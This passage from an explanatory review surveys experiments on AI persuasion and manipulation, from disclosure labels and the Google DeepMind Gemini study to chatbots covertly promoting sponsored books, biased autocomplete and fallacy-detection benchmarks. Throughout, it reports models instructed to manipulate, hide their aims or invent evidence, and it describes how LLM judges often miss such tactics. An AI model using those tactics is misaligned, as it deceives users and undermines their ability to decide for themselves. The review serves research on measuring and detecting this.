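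Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label probably failed to reduce the effect because it added no new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI. The full disclosure roughly halved the effect even though the chatbot used the same model and instructions, so the content of its arguments cannot have been the only thing that mattered.

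This seems to conflict with the Overt version in *Just the Facts*, where knowing the AI's aim made no clear difference. But that comparison was imprecise, and its interval includes a loss of about 6 points, more than half the effect. The disclosures also differed. Learning that an AI will try to change your mind is less alarming than reading that a campaign has told it to conceal this from you. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they tested the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't say which put people off.

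### Mediation analysis

Changing an ingredient shows that it matters, but not how. Mediation analysis is a statistical method that tries to estimate how much of an effect came through each possible route. Suppose the information prompt makes a model state 10 more claims per conversation, and people tend to move 0.3 points further for each additional claim they hear. The analysis would then attribute 3 points of the prompt's effect to the extra claims.

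**Effect through claims = 10 × 0.3 = 3 points**

If the prompt's total effect is 4 points, the remaining point must have come about in some other way.

Randomisation supports the estimate of 10 but not the estimate of 0.3, because the experiment didn't randomly assign how many claims each participant heard. A curious participant might ask more questions, hear more claims as a result, and also be more willing to change their mind. Some of the 0.3 would then be due to curiosity. Mediation analysis assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the supposed mechanism and the outcome, and the data alone can't confirm this.

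Costello and colleagues used the method on 659 of their conversations. GPT-4o rated each opening message for five kinds of strategy. Belief fell more after messages with more facts and evidence, and after messages that cited more sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear association with the outcome. Because GPT-4o rated only opening messages, participants' later replies couldn't have influenced the ratings. But the opening message responded to the theory the participant had described. A theory full of checkable details gives a debunker more specific claims to answer, and those details may also make its believers easier to persuade.

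The analysis attributes a loss of 11 points to the missing facts and evidence in the No Facts version, but that version's effect was only about 7 points smaller than the baseline's. Either the 11-point estimate is too high, or something outside the five categories made those conversations more persuasive. The direction of the result is believable because it agrees with the randomised comparison, but the size isn't.

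The order of measurement also matters. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the full disclosure changed their opinions less and reported arguing back more in their heads. They reported this after rating their opinions. Arguing back may explain why they changed less, but they may also have concluded that they must have argued back because they had just given an unchanged rating.

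A supposed mechanism can be strongly associated with persuasion even though the feature being tested may not work through it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, before and after an AI argued against it. The researchers kept the counterarguments identical but varied whether the AI was warm and whether it tailored its explanations. People who trusted the AI more were more persuaded, but the researchers found no effect of warmth or tailoring through trust. The most persuasive version was neutral and untailored.

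### Tracing beliefs and asking people why

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when someone changed their mind. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5. The participants fell into two groups, with 44 people who barely changed their belief and 40 who moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back. An average across both groups would describe almost none of them. The early movement also fits with the finding that a single message can have much of the persuasive effect of a whole conversation.

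Tracing shows when a belief moved but only suggests why. An effect of the opening message could come from its content or from its being read first. In a subset of 32 conversations, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, but GPT-5 may have used them when participants were already resisting. Moore and colleagues call their findings on behaviour provisional. Rating a belief repeatedly may also change it, for instance by encouraging people to stick to their last answer. An evaluator could test for this by randomly assigning some participants to answer after each message and others to answer only at the end.

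Researchers can also ask participants what persuaded them. In *Just the Facts*, participants whose belief fell after a debunking conversation explained what they had found persuasive. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own reasons, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief hadn't changed complained of shallow answers, too little evidence or bias.

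These answers are consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on their own. The question was about what made the AI's comments persuasive, so it presupposed that the comments had changed people's minds. People may also have cited evidence because it is a more respectable reason for changing one's mind than being tired or impressed.

The Save the Children experiment shows how unreliable such reports can be. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants still rated it above the human canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire, including stirring emotions and helping them make a specific plan. The researchers suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated everything about their partner more highly.

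### What people think they are talking to

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that randomised trials treat the AI as the same stimulus for everybody, when its influence depends on what each person believes it to be. One person may think it has read everything, while another may think it just repeats its makers' views. If so, researchers might credit the AI's arguments with an effect that depends on what people believe about the AI.

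Their examples come from transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy experiments. Some participants dismissed the chatbot for what they saw as human failings, especially gullibility. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others said that liberals program all chatbots. The model also often behaved like a motivational interviewer, a counsellor who affirms, reflects and asks open questions, although its instructions didn't mention this.

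Random assignment spreads people's ideas about AI evenly across the groups, so these ideas can't create a difference between the groups where none exists, but they can affect how large the difference is and for whom. Trials can measure this influence if researchers ask participants what they think of AI. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that debunking worked better on people who trusted AI more, lowering belief by about 2 more points for each step up a seven-point trust scale. It still lowered belief by 10.7 points among those with fairly low trust.

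Transcripts can suggest what may have moved people, and researchers can then test it in a trial. Argyle and colleagues included motivational interviewing as one of their strategies, and it was often the least effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr changed what people knew about the chatbot, which made a large difference. Transcripts alone can't settle such questions, because a person who calls a chatbot naive may have rejected its conclusion first and found the reason afterwards.

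### Facts and apparent facts

Most of these experiments support the claim that AI persuades people with facts. Rational persuasion is supposed to use relevant facts, but in the experiments on political issues, a "fact" is any statement specific enough to check, whether or not it is true.

Listeners don't seem to check whether claims are accurate. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in their persuasion effects. Counting only accurate claims lowered that figure to 75%, when it should have raised it if listeners were discounting the false ones. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was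 as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These are correlations, but they fit the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-4o promoted mostly false theories about as effectively as it debunked them, as long as its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

"Facts persuade" therefore means that apparent facts persuade. An evaluator who finds that a model persuades people with evidence has learned what kind of message works, but still has to check whether the evidence is true and what the model left out, because accurate claims can also mislead.

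## Telling manipulation from honest persuasion

An evaluator who also wants to know whether a persuader was honest needs a definition of manipulation precise enough to apply to a conversation. Some philosophers define manipulation as bypassing someone's reason, but they disagree about what that involves, and others define it differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People would ordinarily call any of these manipulation, but saying what they have in common is much harder.

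### Four accounts of manipulation

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason makes the category either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, the definition covers only influence that never enters a person's deliberations, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. That would clear Irving of everything, because Tonya can think about a guilt trip while it is happening. Counting every influence that works by something other than reasons would include a job candidate who wears a suit to an interview to make an impression, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he will be like at work, but hardly anyone would call him a manipulator.

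Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or judgement), but not nagging, because a parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone knows exactly what is going on.

Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to put someone into a faulty mental state. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but it has difficulty explaining peer pressure, because a boy who smokes to keep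 his friends may be right that they would otherwise drop him. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure as a separate kind of manipulation, somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion.

Michael Klenk identifies manipulation by how the persuader chose the method. The subtitle of his 2022 article on online manipulation calls it "sometimes hidden, always careless". In his view, a manipulator wants someone to believe or do something and doesn't care whether the method shows them a reason to do so. This definition covers both the nagging teenager and Iago, but it may also cover the man in the suit, which counts against it.

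Klenk's account is easier to apply when testing AI because evaluators don't have to decide whether a model intends to deceive. When a reward model picks the replies, the choice doesn't depend on whether they give good reasons, so the procedure is careless in Klenk's sense even when the chosen reply is accurate.

Manipulation also has to be distinguished from deception, coercion and nudging. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats deception as the special case in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them unchanged and interferes with the choice between them. A robber with a gun is coercing you, while a salesman who hints at a rival buyer to make you panic is manipulating you. Nudging changes how the options are presented,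 such as by putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria.

People disagree about whether nudges can be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. Because a surgeon has to mention one figure first, some defenders of nudging conclude that deliberately choosing which one can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle anyone to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. A chatbot faces the same choice as the surgeon in every answer, since it has to put something first and leave something out. These choices can create a false impression even when every statement is true, which is called paltering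 and needs its own tests.

### Three hard cases

All four accounts condemn Iago. They come apart on people who are less obviously villains:

- A doctor shows a smoker photographs of diseased lungs.
- A chatbot tells a hesitant user that somebody so intelligent will surely see that a vaccine is safe. The user is pleased and comes to believe it, and the vaccine is indeed safe.
- A woman who has misread a fund's accounts sincerely recommends it to a friend and shows him her figures.

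| Account | Frightening photographs | Flattery towards a true belief | Sincere mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Yes, if appeals to emotion count as bypassing it | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless the user sees through it | No |
| Faulty mental state | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | Probably, since a compliment gets undue weight | Disputed |
| Carelessness | Only if the doctor doesn't care whether they show a real risk | Yes | No |

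By Noggle's test, whether the photographs are manipulative depends on how dangerous smoking is, which is a fact outside the conversation. A judge that looks only for frightening language will therefore confuse warnings with scaremongering.

The flattered user, like the resident who heard about the nonexistent bypass study, ends up with a more accurate belief, but by bad means. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, holds that manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

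Theorists who explain manipulation in terms of faulty mental states disagree about the sincere mistake. Noggle goes by what the persuader regards as faulty, so the woman is innocent. Others go by what actually is faulty, which would make her a manipulator without knowing it. Applied to chatbots, this objective standard would count every factual error as manipulation, although it would avoid the difficulty of establishing whether they are sincere. It seems better to record the error as inaccuracy and judge manipulation by how the persuader went about persuading.

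### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done to someone's ability to decide for themselves, and by their definition all manipulation involves it, including failed attempts. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is against the person's interests. The flattered user suffers only process harm. The man who buys the bad fund suffers a bad outcome, but nobody manipulated him.

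The European Union's AI Act focuses more on outcomes than on process, since Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that testing before release also has to cover how a model persuades, because developers can observe what it writes long before they can observe what happens to its users. If some tactics reliably led to bad outcomes, counting them would also give early warning with little effort.

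Their study tests whether it would be by measuring propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one. Efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, compared with a group that didn't. The researchers call this persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because honest arguments in the same conversation may have caused some of the change. Efficacy also doesn't measure whether the change was bad for anyone, so it is a rather indirect measure of outcome harm.

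### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with a version that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for police use of live facial recognition, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. Others talked with a version that had the goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. The results therefore show how much the AI added to the effect of one-sided cards, which is less than its whole effect.

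In the policy experiments, participants rated a proposal before and after either reading the cards or exchanging at least five rounds of messages with the model. The researchers then invited them to sign a petition and to donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, which participants later learned was fictitious. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

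An LLM judge searched the model's replies for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear, which exaggerate a real danger or invent one
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the listener's environment, such as the news media or the people around them
- casting doubt on the listener's own perception or memory
- false promises of a reward
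- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The definition of a fear appeal sensibly excludes accurate warnings, such as the doctor's photographs. But the list of cues surprisingly omits invented evidence, which is one of the clearest forms of deception. A chatbot that cites a nonexistent study on the safety of a bypass uses none of the listed cues. A model could therefore score zero for propensity and still lie constantly, so this measure needs to be paired with a fact-check. The list also omits fallacies, which require a separate check of the reasoning.

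The researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments. In the table, a belief was "strengthened" if someone moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale they already favoured, and "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint to the persuader's side. The outcome percentages are based on the study's participant counts.

| Public policy | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
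|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The share of replies with a cue more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but little else changed. Both versions of the AI were more effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs, flipping them and getting signatures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Donations did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

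This doesn't show that manipulative tactics are useless. Even the model told to manipulate used no manipulative cue in about 70% of its replies. Each AI group also had only a little over 500 people whose beliefs could flip, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of several points.

Results were more mixed in the other subjects. In finance, the manipulative version strengthened the existing preference of 49% of those who could show this change, compared with 42% for the version with only a goal and 17% for the cards. In health, it flipped 55% of preferences, compared with 41% for the version with only a goal and 46% for the cards. So instructions to manipulate sometimes made the model more effective, but nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so we can't be certain that the cues were responsible. The data support little more than Akbulut and colleagues' conclusion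 that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

They also looked at which cues went with which outcomes. In the corrected version of the paper, which fixes a data-filtering error, people were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the model's favour when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their environment. These are correlations, not adjusted for the number of tests. As with GPT-5's appeals to authority, the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

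Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 tests, while British and American participants mostly resembled each other. But these tests pooled the AI groups with the card readers, so they don't show that any country is more vulnerable to AI. They do show that people in different countries respond differently to the whole procedure, which is a good reason not to generalise from one country.

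The reliability of the cue counts depends on the judge. It was 94.8% accurate on examples that outside experts had labelled as clear cases, but it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Human ratings are also a weak standard for hard cases. On a small sample of them, the experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with ordinary raters was about chance (−0.046). Such errors are probably too small to explain the gap between 30.3% and 8.8%, unless the judge erred very differently in the two conditions, but both percentages could be far from the true rates.

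Tests with simulated users can overstate how often a model uses manipulative cues. When another language model played the participant, these cues appeared in 64.5% of replies if the tested model was told to manipulate and 22.3% if it was given only a goal, more than double the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A developer who tests only with simulated users might therefore rank two versions correctly but get the actual rates badly wrong. The simulations did provide a useful baseline of 1.9%, the rate when the model was told simply to help the user decide.

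### Whether people notice the influence

If manipulation is hidden influence, one way to test for it is to ask people whether they noticed anything. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They made a random fifth of the books "sponsored" and had the system promote them. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books.

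| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these zeros account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the books they named.

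Because sponsorship was assigned at random, this is a cleaner test than most. A recommender that went only by readers' tastes would have picked a sponsored book about a fifth of the time, so the rise to 61.2% can't have come from the sponsored books being better. The chatbot may have given true reasons for liking those books, but chance determined which ones it promoted. This is close to what Klenk means by carelessness. Evaluators could also use random sponsorship to test other kinds of advice.

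The labels reduced the chatbot's success by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The labelled version ran a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison isn't strictly randomised, and the labels may still have a modest benefit. With the labels, detection accuracy was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the question understates what they noticed.

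Most participants did not regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. After they learned which books the system had promoted, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive versions. People can apparently be steered without noticing and mostly not mind when they find out. On the hidden-influence account this is still manipulation, though the outcome may do little harm when the stakes are as low as the choice of a book.

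Influence can be even harder to spot when the AI isn't visibly arguing. In a *Science Advances* study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2,582 people wrote short essays on social issues, some with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that in the first experiment the suggestions favoured standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, people who saw them ended up nearly half a point closer to that view than people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, and reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

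Most of these writers called the AI reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. But some of the writers may have been right, because a minority could have produced most of the average shift. To show that people fail to notice their own change, researchers would have to compare each person's denial with how much that person's opinion changed.

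In the second experiment, researchers told some people beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift.

Other warnings have helped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr roughly halved a chatbot's effect by showing people its full instructions, including the order to hide its aim. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. Their strongest warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%, and a milder version reduced it by 23%. Both had significantly more effect than a notice that AI can be biased, which didn't specify a direction. Perhaps people discount a source when they learn that it is working against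 them, but take little notice when they learn only that it is biased, as most sources are.

However, ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful in that experiment, and it was correcting beliefs that economists broadly agree are wrong, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, and as a result held on to more of their mistakes, so a warning that reduces persuasion doesn't necessarily protect people.

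### Interfaces that flag tactics

A more specific warning would point to the manipulative sentence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that does this during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags on each reply that used a tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing the reader and the hidden incentive it might serve.

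Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the interface, and 3.3 points with it. Participants with the interface also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased, but they challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed the content in 28.4% and carried on without resisting in 40.5%. Everyone with the interface got the general notice, the tags and the revealed incentive, so the experiment can't show which of these protected participants most.

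The flags came from the chatbot itself, which had to state before each reply which tactic it would use, if any. The interface passed this on to the user. A user of someone else's chatbot can't see such a plan. Smith and colleagues tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The Google DeepMind judge showed the same weakness on hard cases. This weakness currently limits both automatic warnings and automatic measures of propensity.

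The experiment also had no honest chatbot. False flags on honest advice, or just the notice that a chatbot could be manipulative, could make people reject good advice as readily as bad. The experiment with economic misconceptions suggests this is a real risk. A fuller test would randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative adviser, with or without the interface. Suppose the interface cut the manipulative adviser's effect from 15 points to 3. If it also cut the honest adviser's effect from 15 points to 4, it would have done almost nothing to help people tell the two apart, whereas a drop to only 14 would mean it had helped.

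## Detecting faulty reasoning

A chatbot can avoid every manipulative cue, state only true facts and still argue badly. Suppose a chatbot promoting surveillance cameras tells a voter that a nearby town installed cameras and that crime fell afterwards, so the cameras cut crime. Both facts pass a fact-check, but they don't show that the cameras had any effect.

Reasoning is faulty when the stated premises (the reasons given) would fail to support the conclusion even if they were all true. Whether the premises are in fact true is a separate matter, and so is whether the conclusion is. All eight combinations can occur:

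| Premises | Reasoning | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Good | True | All mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, so whales breathe air. |
| True | Good | False | Nearly all mammals bear live young and the platypus is a mammal, so it bears live young. |
| True | Faulty | True | Whales are very large, so they are mammals. |
| True | Faulty | False | Whales live in the sea, so they are fish. |
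| False | Good | True | All fish are mammals and whales are fish, so whales are mammals. |
| False | Good | False | Everything in the sea is a fish and whales live in the sea, so whales are fish. |
| False | Faulty | True | Whales have feathers, so they are mammals. |
| False | Faulty | False | Whales have feathers, so they are fish. |

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) counts an argument as a fallacy unless its premises guarantee the conclusion. By that standard, nearly every argument about policy is a fallacy, because evidence about policy only makes a conclusion more likely. So is the argument that platypuses bear live young because they are mammals and most mammals do. Platypuses actually lay eggs, but someone who knew only those two premises would be right to expect live young. A looser standard suits persuasion better, although evaluators then have to decide how much support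 is enough.

One speaker might argue that whales are fish because they live in the sea. Another might make the same argument but also state that everything in the sea is a fish. An evaluator could record the same mistake as faulty reasoning in the first case and as a false premise in the second.

### Working through one argument

Argument reconstruction means writing out an argument's conclusion, its stated premises and whatever unstated premise it needs. For the cameras, the result is:

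1. The town installed cameras.
2. Crime fell afterwards.
3. Unstated: crime would not have fallen as much without the cameras.
4. So the cameras cut crime.

The argument works if the third line is true, but the chatbot gave no reason to believe it. Critical questions help to test such a gap. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued more than sixty common patterns of everyday argument, called argumentation schemes, each with questions that a good argument of that kind should be able to answer. For this one, an evaluator might ask:

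- Was crime already falling before the cameras arrived?
- Did anything else change at the same time, such as the number of police patrols?
- Did the town buy the cameras after an unusually bad year, when crime would probably have dropped back anyway?
- Did the crime just move to streets without cameras?

Evidence from comparison towns could repair the argument. Suppose recorded crimes fell from 1,000 to 800 a year in the town with cameras, and from 1,000 to 900 in similar towns that had an equally bad year but bought no cameras. About half of the town's fall would then probably have happened anyway, leaving roughly 100 fewer crimes to credit to the cameras. If crimes in the comparison towns had also fallen to 800, there would be no reason to credit the cameras. Persuasion experiments use a comparison group for the same reason.

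The repaired argument still leaves the question about other streets open and assumes that policing changed in similar ways everywhere, but it now gives a reason for the missing premise. The original argument's failure doesn't show that cameras are useless, so an evaluator should record its conclusion as unsupported, not false.

### Doing this for thousands of conversations

An evaluator can instruct a language model to follow the same steps for every argument in a transcript:

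1. Extract the conclusion and the stated premises.
2. Write down the unstated premise the argument depends on.
3. Generate critical questions for that kind of argument.
4. Check whether the persuader answered them.
5. Grade how well the premises would support the conclusion if they were true, and fact-check them separately.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time. For the first step, Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a research competition, gave entrants Reddit comments already divided into a claim and its "supports". In its example, someone concludes that Honda is an unreliable brand because a friend's car died at 80,000 miles and their own needed its transmission fixed twice.

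For the third step, *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provides about 5,000 hand-checked questions. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning entry in a competition, used two prompts. The first gave a model the text, the argumentation schemes in it and question templates for those schemes. The second told the model to act as a "very strict critical and sceptical judge" and pick the three questions most worth asking before accepting the argument.

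Critical questions are particularly useful in conversations because an evaluator can ask the persuader to answer them. For example, if a chatbot argues that a policy reduced crime because crime fell afterwards, the evaluator can ask whether crime would have fallen anyway. If the chatbot replies with figures from comparison towns, it had a better argument than it first gave, but if it only repeats that crime fell, it probably had no better argument to give.

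### Labelling fallacies

A quicker method is to have a model look for named fallacies, such as hasty generalisation (the Honda argument) or false dilemma (pretending there are only two options). Jin and colleagues released early datasets for this in 2022. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) reports that they contain 2,449 examples, mostly from quiz websites, and another 1,079 from news articles about climate change.

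Fallacies were hard to detect in real articles. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) reports that Jin and colleagues' best F1 score on the climate texts was 0.21, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of fallacies that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

For MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues spent 130 person-hours relabelling 200 texts from earlier datasets, and they allowed more than one correct label for a passage. For example, the claim that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one could be labelled a false cause, if the two results are unrelated, or an oversimplified cause, if winning helps but other things matter too. GPT-3.5 scored 0.627 at detecting whether a text contained a fallacy and 0.138 at naming the fallacy. Four people who labelled 20 of the texts averaged 0.749 and 0.186, so the model's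 limitations only partly explain its low scores.

Experts don't agree closely about fallacies even after long discussion. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025), two experts labelled 1,440 Italian social media posts for 20 types of fallacy, spending about 380 person-hours on five rounds of labelling and discussion. Their final agreement, out of a possible 1, was 0.62 on which words contained a fallacy and 0.54 on which fallacy it was. Agreement was lowest for cherry picking, at 0.34.

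*FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) reports on a competition that used these posts as test material. Entrants had to list the fallacies in each post. The best system had an F1 score of 56.4 out of 100, and the best one built on a large language model (from OpenAI) scored 49.7. When every fallacy type counted equally, the OpenAI entry came first, but with only 36.8. No system scored above 12.5 on cherry picking, which had few training examples and is defined by evidence that the post leaves out.

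The scores also cover more than reasoning, since the 20 types include slogans and loaded language, which can accompany a good argument. Helwe and colleagues left out flag waving because they considered it a rhetorical technique rather than a fallacy.

Datasets of persuasion techniques show a similar pattern. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), annotators agreed closely on whether an article was propaganda (0.81 to 0.85). But in the older dataset that the researchers used to train a technique detector, annotators' initial agreement on which passages used which techniques was only 0.24 to 0.28. Agreement rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after the annotators reconciled their labels with a third person.

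Newer models label persuasion techniques about as consistently as people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two researchers had an agreement score of 0.66 with each other, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.57 with one and 0.74 with the other. But scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different lists of techniques. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Must Read*, describe lists ranging from 8 to 40 techniques.

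### Why labels mislead

Many fallacies closely resemble sound arguments. Citing a climatologist about the climate is a sound appeal to authority and citing a talk-show host is a fallacious one, though the two sentences can be identical apart from the name. A detector that flags every appeal to authority would wrongly flag a debunking chatbot for quoting structural engineers on why the Twin Towers fell.

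Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, tested whether detectors can distinguish fallacies from sound arguments with the same pattern. Existing datasets hardly test this. Among 183 supposedly valid items from four of them, annotators found only three sound arguments that used the same pattern as a listed fallacy. The rest were mostly off-topic remarks, unsupported opinions or other kinds of argument.

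The researchers therefore took several hundred fallacies from a dataset of news comments and had a model write a sound argument to match each one, on the same topic and with the same pattern. Three people checked a sample of these arguments and judged 93% of them valid. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged a sound argument.

| Detector | Dataset's own valid items | Sound look-alikes |
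|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the dataset | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The researchers also wrote sound arguments that used a different pattern from the original fallacy. The trained classifier labelled 85.9% of these as the fallacy that matched their new pattern. It had learned to recognise kinds of argument but not to distinguish proper uses from improper ones.

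The results for the language models are less clear. All three had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, which may have made them perform worse. When asked only whether an argument was fallacious, all three flagged the look-alikes less often than the dataset's own valid items, perhaps because so many of those valid items are poorly argued. Evaluators who want to know whether an argument is faulty should probably ask that directly and ask which fallacy it is afterwards.

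Touché's competition also included sound arguments that resemble fallacies. In the published results (Touché, 2026), the best system working from the original comments missed 22% of the fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound arguments. The organisers' simple language-model baseline flagged 77% of each, so its flags did not distinguish between them.

Scores were much higher on a second version of the comments, which the organisers had rewritten with knowledge of the correct labels. The best F1 score was 0.957, compared with 0.807 on the originals. But the rewriting partly gave the answers away by making the fallacies more explicit than real persuaders usually do. In the Honda example, the new version added that two bad cars were "all the proof anyone needs". Even a simple program that only weighs which words appear scored 0.884.

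Unstated premises also cause careful readers to disagree. Helwe and colleagues point out that "Are you for America? Vote for me" is a false dilemma only to readers who hear an implied "or else you're against it". Writing out the argument with its implied premises at least shows where readers differ, which a fallacy label alone doesn't.

### What sways an LLM judge

An LLM judge can also grade the reasoning directly, without the labels, but its grades match people's only moderately. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) had models compare arguments in pairs and turned the results into rankings. These rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure.

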